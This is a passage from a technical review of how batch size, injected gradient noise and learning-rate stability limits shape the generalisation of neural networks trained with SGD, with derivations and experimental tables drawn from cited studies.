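The noise closed the whole gap at both larger batch sizes, so not every alternative to a penalty fails as grafting did on CIFAR-100. However, the plain run at batch size 5,000 is a weak baseline. Novack and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 66.45% at a similar batch size without momentum or weight decay. Wu and colleagues tuned the size of the noise but list only one initial learning rate for this network, so a better learning rate might have closed part of the 17-point gap. The comparison also includes no batch size below 500.

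Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, increased the noise without changing the learning rate or batch size. Their large-batch runs generalised better than small-batch training.

These experiments only partly separate the effect of noise from that of the penalty. The average squared length of Wu and colleagues' noise is the average squared per-example gradient divided by b. Near a minimum, this is almost the same as Γ/b, the variance term that small-batch SGD penalises in theory. The noise is therefore strongest where the penalty is largest, and it may push the parameters away from the same regions as the penalty does.

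### Noise that cancels itself

Noise can also work without following the gradients of individual examples if each random push cancels the previous one. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, drew a random vector ξ at every step and added the difference between the new vector and the old one:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\nabla L(\theta_k) + (\xi_{k+1} - \xi_k).$$

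Here, the pushes over N steps add up to ξ_N − ξ₀, however large N is, whereas with ordinary independent noise the total push grows in proportion to √N.

The effect is easier to see after subtracting the current noise from the parameters. With z = θ − ξ, the update becomes

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\nabla L(z_k + \xi_k).$$

Each step uses the gradient at a randomly shifted point. With one parameter and noise of variance σ², the average of L′(z + ξ) is approximately L′(z) + (σ²/2)L‴(z), which is the slope of L + (σ²/2)L″. With many parameters, the average step descends

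$$L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Anticorrelated noise therefore acts on average as a penalty on curvature.

Orvieto and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ½v²‖u‖², where v is a single number and u is a list of d numbers. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum, and the total curvature there is ‖u‖². Gradient descent stops when it reaches one of these minima. Noise keeps v away from zero, and the resulting gradient shrinks u, which leads to flatter minima. But independent noise also pushes u in random directions, which in many dimensions usually moves it further from the origin. In an experiment with d = 100, independent noise raised ‖u‖² to more than four times its starting value, while anticorrelated noise reduced it to less than a quarter of that value.

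They then trained a network similar to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 7,500 images, and stopped the noise after 250 epochs so that training could settle. The final accuracy was higher than with SGD using batches of 128. Independent noise did worse than anticorrelated noise at every strength they tried. But both batch sizes used a learning rate of 0.05, so the SGD baseline may not have been the best possible.

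In another run, Orvieto and colleagues added the noise only after large-batch training had converged, and anticorrelated noise raised accuracy almost to SGD's level. Barrett and Dherin's full-batch penalty could not have done this, because it leaves every local minimum in place. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) describes more generally how gradient descent stops when it reaches the set of minima unless noise keeps it moving.

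Novack and colleagues repeated the method on CIFAR-100 without momentum. Small-batch SGD reached 71.21%, and plain large-batch training 66.17%.

| Learning rate | Noise variance 0.001 | Noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.78% | 62.52% |
| 0.1 | 64.90% | 64.55% |
| 0.5 | 65.44% | 67.54% |

The best run recovered 27% of the gap. It used the highest learning rate and the strongest noise in the search, so higher values might have worked better. The original experiment used a momentum of 0.9, which made a learning rate of 0.05 roughly equivalent to 0.5 without momentum, and only the bottom row reaches that level. The CIFAR-10 result does not carry over easily to CIFAR-100, but the search was too narrow to show that the method fails there.

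### A gap that remains after tuning

Smith, Elsen and De provide the best evidence that poor tuning is not the only reason large batches do worse. They repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on CIFAR-100 with a 28-10 Wide-ResNet, using the same number of steps and a tuned learning rate at every batch size. The drop in accuracy with large batches was bigger than on CIFAR-10. Each accuracy is the average of the best 12 of 15 runs. Batch normalisation always used groups of 64 images, so it did not change with the batch size.

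| Batch size | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Best effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 80.2% | 0.132 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 79.6% | 0.073 | 32 |
| 8,192 | 78.1% | 0.045 | 32 |
| 16,384 | 72.2% | 0.156 | 2 |

The most informative comparison is between batch sizes of 2,048 and 8,192. With the same number of steps and its own tuned learning rate, the larger batch reached a training loss a third as high, but its test accuracy was 2.1 points lower, so slow optimisation cannot explain the drop. The much larger drop at 16,384 is harder to interpret because the training loss rose and the best learning rate fell sixteenfold. High learning rates may have made training unstable at that size, in which case gradient clipping might have helped.

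For the same number of steps, training with larger batches also uses each image more often, which could cause overfitting. Smith, Elsen and De checked this on CIFAR-10 and found that shorter runs did not improve accuracy with batches of 16,384. Overfitting is a more serious concern in their experiment with a small language model. Its test perplexity (lower is better) rose from 81.67 with batches of 64 to 92.19 with batches of 256, while its training perplexity fell from 23.25 to 15.74. Training made 160 passes through the text with the larger batches and 40 with the smaller ones. In separate runs with batches of 64, test perplexity began to rise after 56 passes, so the extra passes probably explain part of the difference.

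Smith, Elsen and De also found that the learning rate that is best for test accuracy differs from the one that best fits the training set. When they lengthened training from 50 to 6,400 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 64, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell sixteenfold, but the one that gave the highest test accuracy only halved. A high learning rate therefore has a benefit beyond faster training. They attribute this benefit to noise, but the implicit gradient-norm penalty also grows with the learning rate and could explain the same result.

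The search covered only schedules that hold the learning rate constant for half of training and then lower it in regular steps. Such schedules cannot reproduce the step lengths of iterative grafting, which respond to the current gradients. The grafting results suggest that better step lengths might have closed much of the gap on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where they helped ResNet-18 much less, there is a stronger case that large-batch training lacks a form of regularisation.

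### When different methods reach the same accuracy

Adding a gradient penalty, changing the step lengths, or injecting structured or anticorrelated noise can each make large-batch training match or nearly match small-batch SGD on CIFAR-10. Because several different changes can do this, a match by any one of them is weak evidence about how SGD works.

Flatness alone cannot explain why all these methods work, although flatter minima are the obvious candidate for a cause they might share. Balsubramani found a link between sharpness and generalisation across batch sizes, but it did not hold across optimisers. In a comparison of momentum settings on a ResNet-20, plain SGD had by far the highest sharpness, around 1,000 compared with about 200 or less for the others, but the smallest difference between test and training loss.

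Orvieto and colleagues added anticorrelated noise to small-batch SGD and accuracy improved further. If the noise only supplied what large batches lack, it should have brought little benefit there, so it probably has a benefit of its own.

The methods no longer give the same result on harder datasets. In Novack and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-100, the Fisher penalty recovered 104% of the gap, the gradient-norm penalty 83%, iterative grafting 44%, anticorrelated noise 27% and normalised gradient descent 13%. The two penalties use the full gradients of small groups of examples, iterative grafting uses only the lengths of those gradients, and anticorrelated noise and normalised gradient descent do not use them at all. Wu and colleagues' noise, which uses the gradient of every example, also closed the gap on CIFAR-100.

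This pattern suggests that large-batch training needs information about how examples differ, which either a penalty or noise can supply. The evidence comes from few networks, with uneven tuning, and the VGG16 result shows that adjusting step length is sometimes nearly enough. Novack and colleagues did not include Wu and colleagues' structured noise in their comparison. Comparing it with the penalties on the same network, with equally careful tuning, would show whether noise and a penalty work equally well on a dataset where most other methods fall short.

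## Learning rates too large for the derivation

The gradient-norm penalties of Barrett and Dherin and of Smith and colleagues come from expansions that hold only while the learning rate times the curvature of the loss stays small. In full-batch training of ordinary networks, that product tends to grow to about 2 in the direction of greatest curvature and stay there, well outside the range where the expansions hold. According to later work, the learning rate in this regime sets an upper limit on sharpness (the curvature in that direction), and small batches reduce sharpness further. This may explain the benefit of small batches better than a gradient-norm penalty does, but experiments so far do not distinguish between the two explanations.

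### The stability limit

As before, one gradient step on the parabola (k/2)x² multiplies x by 1 − ηk. The steps shrink x only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

$$0 < k < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Above the limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side, so x changes sign and grows.

A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into independent parabolas along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the steepest becomes unstable first as the learning rate increases. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the two coordinates by −0.8 and 0.91 each step, so both shrink. A rate of 0.11 multiplies them by −1.2 and 0.89, so training diverges along the steep direction while still converging along the shallow one.

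A quadratic approximates a network's loss near any point, so classical theory recommends a learning rate η low enough to keep sharpness below 2/η.

### Sharpness rises to the limit

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness tends to keep rising during full-batch training for as long as it is below 2/η. They called this *progressive sharpening*. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying stable along that whole path would require a learning rate below 0.0009. At a learning rate of 0.1, 2/η is only 20.

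They also trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. After sharpness passed 200, the parameters swung back and forth along the steepest direction by growing amounts, as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. However, training did not diverge. Sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss rose and fell from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Standard networks on CIFAR-10 reached this regime, called the edge of stability, at every reasonable learning rate.

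In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate after 6,000 steps, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit. The larger learning rate had evidently been keeping training out of sharper regions.

A moderately lower learning rate doesn't keep the modified loss accurate, because halving η doubles the sharpness k that training can reach. If training lasts long enough, ηk returns to 2, where the modified flow no longer follows the gradient steps.

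Sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. It tends to fall at the end of training with the usual classification loss.

### Central flows

Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why training at the edge does not diverge. Suppose the parameters have swung a distance x along the steepest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L + xS\,u + \frac{x^2}{2}\nabla S,$$

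where S is the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest. The swings alternate in sign, so the middle term nearly cancels over two steps. The last term depends on x² and does not cancel, so it moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. Large swings thus bring sharpness back below the limit, and then the swings shrink.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged over the swings to obtain a smooth path, the *central flow*. With one unstable direction, it is

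$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L - \frac{s}{2}\nabla S,$$

where s is the average squared size of the swings. Below the limit, s is zero and the path is gradient flow. At the limit, s takes the value that stops sharpness from rising. Sharpness changes along this path at the rate −∇L·∇S − (s/2)‖∇S‖², so setting the rate to zero gives

$$s = \frac{-2\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla S}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}.$$

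Substituting this value removes exactly the part of the descent that would raise sharpness. The average path therefore descends the original loss with sharpness constrained to at most 2/η.

The central flow accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of full-batch gradient descent over long runs on several kinds of network. Cohen and colleagues also tested the modified flow with the gradient-norm penalty. It was slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow before training reached the edge of stability, but it failed at the edge, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

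Their derivation was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) later derived the central flow as a formal limit for losses shaped like a steep-walled valley. *Edge Flow* (2026) refines the central flow, which holds sharpness at exactly 2/η. In real training, sharpness overshoots 2/η at first and settles somewhat above it once curvature reaches 2/η in several directions.

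### A limit and a penalty

Barrett and Dherin's penalty has a fixed coefficient of η/4, acts from the first step and fades as the gradient shrinks. The sharpness limit has no effect until training reaches it, and then acts as strongly as needed to keep sharpness near the limit, even if the gradient is small. It also does not distinguish between solutions below the limit.

Their two-parameter model shows the effect of the penalty alone. At a learning rate of 0.025, the limit on sharpness is 80, but sharpness at the starting point a = 2.8, b = 3.5 is about 29. The limit therefore cannot explain why gradient descent ended at a flatter minimum than gradient flow. At a rate of 0.18, where the modified loss stopped describing the path, the limit is 11, and sharpness at the same starting point is far above it.

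So the penalty is a good description of training well below the limit, but the constraint is a better one at the edge, where most practical full-batch training of image networks seems to spend much of its time.

### The edge of stochastic stability

With small batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually settles *below* 2/η, and lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano, in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for another measure of curvature that does settle at the limit. They found one by using each batch's own loss and its own gradient:

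$$\text{Batch Sharpness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_B\left[\nabla L_B^{\top} H_B \nabla L_B\right]}{\mathbb{E}_B\left[\lVert\nabla L_B\rVert^2\right]},$$

where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on batch B. This is an average of the curvature that each step meets in its own direction, with more weight on batches that have large gradients.

A short calculation shows why 2/η matters here. To second order, a step on batch B changes that batch's loss by

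$$-\eta\lVert\nabla L_B\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla L_B^{\top} H_B \nabla L_B.$$

When Batch Sharpness equals 2/η, a step on average leaves the loss unchanged on the examples used to compute it. Above that value, the typical step raises that loss.

Batch Sharpness can be much higher than ordinary sharpness. Suppose two batches have losses (k/2)x² and (k/2)y². Each loss is steep in a direction where the other is flat, so the average loss has a sharpness of k/2, but Batch Sharpness is k. SGD becomes unstable when k exceeds 2/η. At that threshold, the average loss has a sharpness of only 1/η, half of what full-batch descent would tolerate.

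Andreyev and Beneventano trained three kinds of network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss. Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there at every batch size they tried. This alone would be weak evidence of a stability limit, because SGD at a constant learning rate always jitters, and that jitter can hold a similar ratio at 2/η even on a stable quadratic.

They therefore raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training, after Batch Sharpness had reached the limit. The loss spiked, and Batch Sharpness then returned to the new limit. Ordinary sharpness had been below both the old and the new limits, so it could not have caused the spike.

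The rule does not cover all training. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that, with momentum, the level at which Batch Sharpness settles depends on the batch size. At a momentum of 0.9, it can settle near 0.2/η with small batches, whereas the limit for full-batch descent with standard momentum is 3.8/η. Momentum may therefore widen the difference in curvature between batch sizes. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (Oliveira and Savazzi, 2026) finds that networks with an unusual, exponentially decaying activation function do not necessarily train at this edge.

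### How far small batches lower sharpness

In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) tried to explain why the sharpness of the full loss settles at a lower value with small batches. They trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, so the stability limit on sharpness was 2/0.01 = 200.

| Network | Full batch | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
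| Small fully connected network | 207.8 | 207.4 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional network | about 202 | – | about 131 |

Batches of 50 lowered sharpness by 8% in the small network and by 35% in the convolutional one. Liao and colleagues suggest that gradient noise along the steepest direction may be stronger in the convolutional network.

Their explanation adds noise to the swings in Damian and colleagues' account. Let y be the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η, and σ² the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. Each step then changes the average squared swing s to approximately

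$$(1+\eta y)^2 s + \eta^2\sigma^2.$$

Without noise, the swings stay the same size only if y is zero. With noise, every step adds to them, so they stay the same size only if y is negative. For small ηy, this requires y = −ησ²/(2s). As before, s must also be large enough to cancel progressive sharpening. Writing α for the rate at which plain descent raises sharpness, and β for ‖∇S‖², that value is s = 2α/β. Sharpness therefore settles below the limit by

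$$\Delta S = \frac{\eta\beta\sigma^2}{4\alpha}.$$

The noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so the gap should be too. Liao and colleagues found that the gap in the small network fell somewhat faster, in proportion to batch size to the power −1.27. The measured noise also fell faster than expected, with a power of −1.21. One reason may be that their largest batches held a fifth of the training set, which reduces sampling noise further.

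The fit supports the predicted pattern across batch sizes more than the predicted size of the gap, because Liao and colleagues rescaled the prediction to match the gap at batch size 50 before comparing the others. They did this because the absolute value depends heavily on how they measure α. The derivation also assumes that only one direction is at the limit and that the shape of the loss stays nearly constant while it is there. Andreyev and Beneventano had found that no consistent power law held across their networks and learning rates, and that the final sharpness depends on the earlier course of training. The −1.27 may therefore be specific to this network.

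### Could lower sharpness explain the accuracy gap?

Sharpness control is better supported than the penalty as an explanation of how the parameters move. It applies at learning rates where the penalty's derivation fails, and it predicts the flatter solutions that Keskar and colleagues found with small batches. There is less direct evidence that it explains test accuracy, whereas the penalty has raised accuracy in large-batch experiments. Liao and colleagues tracked curvature and noise during training but not test accuracy, and Andreyev and Beneventano leave open how the edge affects performance.

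It is not clear whether lower sharpness causes better predictions. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) cites abundant evidence that flatter minima correlate with better generalisation. But in Balsubramani's comparison of momentum settings, the sharpest solutions had the smallest difference between training and test loss. Cohen and colleagues (2021) stated that they were not claiming a connection between sharpness and generalisation.

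The successful penalty experiments do not settle the matter either, because an explicit penalty also tightens the sharpness limit. Adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the parabola raises its curvature from k to k + ηk²/2. Gradient descent on the penalised loss is then stable only if

$$\eta k + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta k)^2 < 2,$$

which means that k must be below about 1.24/η instead of 2/η. A penalty on small groups can tighten the limit further, because it responds to the curvature of each group's loss. If a penalised large-batch run predicts better, smaller gradients and lower sharpness are both possible reasons.

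The same problem affects *n*-step SGD, which Smith and colleagues used to separate the penalty from the temperature. Replacing one step of size nα with n steps of size α weakens the penalty, but it also raises the stability limit on that batch from 2/(nα) to 2/α. Accuracy should therefore depend on α under both the penalty and the stability accounts. Changing the batch size does not separate them either, because the penalty's variance term and the noise that causes the sharpness gap both shrink as batches grow.

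One of Smith and colleagues' results slightly favours the penalty explanation. On CIFAR-10, the best explicit penalty strength λ at a low learning rate was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best learning rate without a penalty. By the parabola calculation, the curvature limit on each batch was about 304 in the penalised run and 128 in the other. If the sharpness limit alone determined accuracy, there would be no obvious reason for the two optimal values to agree. But nobody measured how sharp those networks became, and the optimal values did not agree on Fashion-MNIST.

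Geiping and colleagues' results are also weak evidence against sharpness control. Adding the penalty at the original peak learning rate raised accuracy, but doubling that rate without the penalty did not, even though it should have halved the sharpness limit. But clipping shortened many steps, so the true limit in those runs is unclear.

The results with Wu and colleagues' structured noise fit the sharpness account better. This noise closed the accuracy gap on CIFAR-100. When Andreyev and Beneventano compared several kinds of noise with SGD at batch size 16, it was also the only kind that kept sharpness well below 2/η. But structured noise is also strongest where the variance penalty is largest, so this evidence does not rule out the penalty as the explanation.

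A cleaner test, which none of these studies reports, would match sharpness without using small batches or a penalty. In Liao and colleagues' convolutional network, a full-batch learning rate of about 0.015 would put the sharpness limit near 131, the level reached with batches of 50. If test accuracy then matched too, sharpness would be the better explanation. If small batches still did better, they would have to help in some way other than through sharpness.

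### Estimating the penalty from single steps

Rudoler and colleagues tested Barrett and Dherin's formula on individual steps. They trained networks with smooth tanh units on MNIST at six widths and seven learning rates, using batches of 128. From each network's best checkpoint, they took five more steps on a fixed set of 2,048 images and estimated the penalty's strength from how far each step departed from gradient flow.

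They report that their method can recover the regularisation that theory predicts, but they show the agreement with this formula only as a plot, without a numerical measure. The plot also multiplies both the estimated and predicted strengths by the number of parameters, which varies by a factor of more than 200 between networks. This spreads out the points and can make the agreement look closer than a direct comparison with η/4 would.

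Even close agreement would be weak evidence about the edge of stability. On a parabola, this method would give 97% of the predicted strength at ηk = 0.1, 74% at ηk = 1 and 57% at ηk = 2. The formula can therefore be roughly right for one step but badly wrong about the path over hundreds, because the swings build up from step to step. All the extra steps also used the same images, so they did not test the variance penalty that Smith and colleagues attribute to small batches.

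Rudoler and colleagues describe the experiment as a calibration of their method, not as proof that the penalty explains test accuracy. Their work on *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training, shows that a penalty can be fitted to trained networks without reproducing their test accuracy. They fitted a penalty on the squared size of the weights to networks trained with dropout, then retrained the networks with that penalty instead of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the fitted penalty and 97.86% with neither. They did not run the same test for the gradient-norm penalty.

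## Proofs in simpler models, and a test with spurious correlations

Real networks are too complicated for exact analysis, so theorists use simpler models to prove what gradient noise does. Noise only adds error in least-squares regression, but in models whose weights are products of parameters, it favours predictors that use few inputs. A penalty can do the same. In practice, two training methods can have the same average accuracy and still rely on different features, as a 2026 study of misleading features shows.

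### Convex problems where full-batch training overfits

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, proved that full-batch training can do much worse than SGD even on convex losses, where every local minimum is global and gradient descent cannot get stuck. They assume that the slope of each example's loss is bounded and that the parameters stay within a ball of radius 1. SGD, using each example once, comes within ε of the lowest possible expected loss on new data after roughly 1/ε² steps, however many parameters there are.

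For full-batch descent with learning rate η and T steps, they constructed a problem in which the excess loss on new data is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{\eta\sqrt{T}+\frac{1}{\eta T},\;1\right\}.$$

Bringing both terms below ε requires η√T to be at most ε and ηT to be at least 1/ε, so T must be at least 1/ε⁴. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, that is 10,000 steps instead of 100. Bassily and colleagues had already shown that this many steps is also enough, given about 1/ε² examples. Full-batch training can therefore match SGD, but each step uses every example, so it computes about a million example gradients, compared with a hundred for SGD.

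In the construction, each example switches each parameter on or off at random. Moving a parameter far below zero raises the loss only on examples where it is on. With enough parameters, some are off in every training example, so moving these far below zero raises the loss on half of all new examples but on none of the training examples. A slight tilt in the loss raises only these parameters above zero, and another term penalises whichever parameter is largest. Each full-batch step then pushes a different one of them down by η. The steps are at right angles to one another, so after T of them the parameters have moved a distance of η√T, and the loss on new data has risen in proportion.

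This is an extreme worst case that needs at least T × 2ⁿ⁺⁵ parameters for n examples and T steps, or about 4 × 10³³ for 100 examples and 100 steps. SGD avoids this failure because each step uses a fresh example, whose gradient on average equals the gradient of the expected loss on new data. That guarantee doesn't cover repeated passes over the same images, so the theorem has little bearing on the CIFAR experiments.

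The "regularization" in the title is a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Amir and colleagues proved that full-batch descent with this penalty, under a standard learning-rate schedule, still needs about 1/ε⁴ steps. They did not study a gradient-norm penalty, but it probably wouldn't help either. Along the path of full-batch descent, all the training examples have almost the same gradient, so the variance penalty is close to zero. The training loss there is also piecewise linear, so the full gradient's length is constant within each piece and penalising it has no effect.

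Amir and colleagues also cite a proof by Dauber and colleagues that, in this convex setting, no regularised loss chosen without regard to the data distribution explains where gradient descent ends up. SGD can also generalise well there for reasons other than a bias towards certain solutions.

### Noise that acts like a smaller starting point

Noise has a more specific benefit in the diagonal linear networks that Karakida and colleagues studied, where each weight has the form u² − v² and u and v are trained. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) assumes more inputs than examples, a predictor that fits every example exactly, and the same small starting value α for all parameters.

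Many predictors then fit the data, and the starting value determines which one gradient flow reaches. A small α favours a low sum of absolute weights, which usually means that few inputs matter, while a large α favours a low sum of squared weights. Pesme and colleagues modelled SGD as a stochastic differential equation whose noise disappears as the training loss reaches zero. They proved that, if the learning rate is low enough, SGD will with high probability reach the exact fit that the same rule selects for a smaller starting value,

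$$\alpha_\infty = \alpha\,\exp\left(-2\eta q\int_0^\infty L\,dt\right),$$

where q is the average squared value of the input in question. The more slowly the training loss falls, the larger the integral and the stronger the preference for few inputs.

The reason is visible in a single step. If an example has input x and prediction error r, the step multiplies u by 1 − ηrx and v by 1 + ηrx, so it multiplies their product uv by

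$$1-\eta^2r^2x^2.$$

Gradient flow keeps uv fixed at α², but every small discrete step shrinks it, as if training had started closer to zero. Full-batch descent follows the same formula, with rx averaged over all examples. Suppose η is 0.1 and there are two examples, one with rx = 1 and the other with rx = −1. The average is zero, so a full-batch step leaves uv unchanged, but a step on either example alone multiplies it by 0.99.

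This difference between a squared average and an average of squares also separates the full-batch penalty from the small-batch one. The shrinkage doesn't require picking examples at random, since going through them in a fixed order shrinks uv too. This calculation suggests that separate updates on single examples are enough, although Pesme and colleagues present their result as a benefit of randomness. Karakida and colleagues later proved that a gradient-norm penalty can also act like a smaller starting point in this model, so it can produce the same kind of preference as the noise.

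Pesme and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 40 examples and 100 inputs, only five of which mattered. They ran SGD from α = 0.01, computed the effective starting values from its losses, and then started full-batch descent from those values. Without any noise, full-batch descent reached approximately the same solution as SGD. This method is not a practical replacement for SGD, because it needs a finished SGD run to find the starting values. Choosing a smaller α instead slows training, because all-zero parameters are a saddle point that training leaves slowly.

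The proof relies on noise built from the examples' inputs, and would fail for noise of equal size in every direction. That agrees with the experiments in which Wu and colleagues' structured noise worked and simpler noise did not. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) later analysed discrete steps of realistic size and found that different batch sizes and learning rates lead to qualitatively different solutions.

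*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that this benefit does not extend to every linear network. It studies networks that multiply several full matrices. Starting from small weights, these networks learn the components of the target one at a time, strongest first. SGD took longer than gradient flow to learn each component but kept the same order, and without label noise it ended in the same place. However, the main analysis assumes unlimited fresh data, for which only one linear predictor has zero loss. SGD's noise therefore could not have changed which predictor the network learned, whereas it can when there are fewer examples than input dimensions.

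*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) gives more direct evidence that gradient noise affects the bias. It studies multi-class classification with a family of optimisers that includes SignSGD and Muon. When variance reduction removed most of the noise from small-batch gradients, the bias of full-batch training returned, so small batches alone were not enough to keep a different bias in that setting.

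### Least squares, where noise only adds error

Ordinary linear regression trains the weights directly instead of building them from squares. *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani, 2020) models SGD on this problem as a stochastic differential equation, starting from zero weights and allowing any input data. It compares SGD after training time t with *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights, at λ = 1/t.

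Gradient flow and ridge regression both shrink the ordinary least-squares solution towards zero. In a direction where the data have variance s, gradient flow has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the distance from zero to that solution by time t. The corresponding fraction for ridge regression is ts/(1 + ts).

| ts | Gradient flow | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
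| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

The two fractions never differ by more than about 30%. Batch noise does not change the average path. The gradient of a squared error is linear in the weights, so its average over noisy positions equals the gradient at their average position. The noise therefore only adds variance, which Ali and colleagues bounded by a quantity proportional to η/B.

In a simulated problem with 100 examples, 500 inputs and batches of 20, stochastic gradient flow had 1.0032 times the error of ridge regression when each method was stopped where it best balanced bias against variance. A penalty describes SGD very well here, but it is a penalty on the weights rather than on the gradient norm, and it comes from stopping early. Noise makes the result slightly worse.

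The contrast with diagonal networks shows that noise helps only if the curvature of the loss varies. A least-squares loss has the same curvature everywhere when the model is linear in its parameters. In a diagonal network the parameters enter as squares, so the curvature varies, and random movement can produce a steady drift towards lower curvature.

### When noise turns into a penalty

In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) worked out that drift for networks with a continuous set of minima. Their main example is *label noise*, where the program adds a random error of +δ or −δ to the correct answer at each step. The weights then keep moving even after the network fits every example.

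A valley with two parameters shows the mechanism. Let the loss be ½k(y)x², so that every point with x = 0 is a minimum and k(y) is the steepness of the valley walls at position y. Label noise adds gradient noise of variance δ²k in the x direction. The average squared distance from the valley floor, s, settles where the noise added at each step balances the pull of the walls:

$$(1-\eta k)^2s+\eta^2\delta^2k=s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\approx\frac{\eta\delta^2}{2}.$$

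Away from the floor, the loss also has a slope of ½k′(y)x² along the valley. This slope is the same for x and −x, so it does not average to zero as x jumps from side to side. Each step moves y by −η²δ²k′(y)/4 on average, towards the part of the valley with gentler walls.

Li and colleagues proved the general version using a 1991 theorem by Katzenberger. They assume a smooth loss whose minima form a smooth surface, and let the learning rate η approach zero while the number of steps grows as 1/η². At a learning rate of 0.01, drifting a fixed distance along the surface takes on the order of 10,000 steps. To isolate this drift, they track the point that gradient flow would reach from the current parameters, which removes the fast movement toward and away from the surface. With label noise, the remaining motion is deterministic in the limit and descends tr(H), the total curvature, along the surface.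 Orvieto and colleagues' anticorrelated noise lowers the same quantity.

Noiseless gradient descent on the loss plus (ηδ²/4)tr(H) would drift at the same speed. That penalty is closely related to the one in Smith and colleagues' formula. At an exact fit, a label error of ±δ gives example i the gradient ±δ∇fᵢ, where fᵢ is the network's output on that example. The average squared norm of these single-example gradients is δ²tr(H), so the penalty is η/4 times that average. It also resembles the Fisher trace penalty, which uses sampled labels.

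This result makes it harder to treat noise and a penalty as competing explanations of SGD's benefit. The noise causes the benefit, since without it the parameters would stop at the first minimum they reached, and the penalty describes what the noise does on average. Removing the noise from SGD would remove the benefit, but a noiseless method with the right penalty could also have it. Geiping and colleagues' full-batch run bears only on this last possibility.

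But the right penalty depends on the noise. Li and colleagues found that when the noise is equally large in every direction, the drift lowers the *product* of the nonzero curvatures instead of their sum, and random movement along the valley remains even in the limit. Label noise is also a simpler case than the SGD most people use, where the sampling noise disappears once the network fits every example exactly, so the drift would stop there.

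Li and colleagues also proved that label noise helps on new data in a model of the same squared form. If only κ of d inputs matter, SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while full-batch descent from very large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. With 10,000 inputs and 500 examples, the expected error of full-batch descent is at least 95% of the error from always predicting zero. This comparison depends on the large starting weights, because gradient descent from small weights also favours solutions that use few inputs. Since the limiting drift is deterministic, a noiseless method that followed it would need no more examples than SGD.

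### Misleading features

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that holds for most training examples but is not what the label means, such as snow behind the huskies in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. To measure how much a network relies on one, researchers divide the test examples into groups, such as dogs with snow and dogs without, and report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

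Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues found that small batches and moderately large learning rates reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations (*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, ICLR, 2026). They report that the effect appears to be unique to SGD and that full-batch descent may even increase this reliance. They attribute the effect to the variance penalty that Smith and colleagues derived.

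An online summary of *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* describes the model used in the proofs. Each example has a reliable feature y, which equals the correct label (+1 or −1), and a misleading feature Bz. The sign z matches y in all but a small share ρ of examples, and the factor B makes the misleading feature larger. A linear classifier has weights w_y and w_z on the two features and is trained with the exponential loss e^(−margin), where a larger margin means a more confident correct answer.

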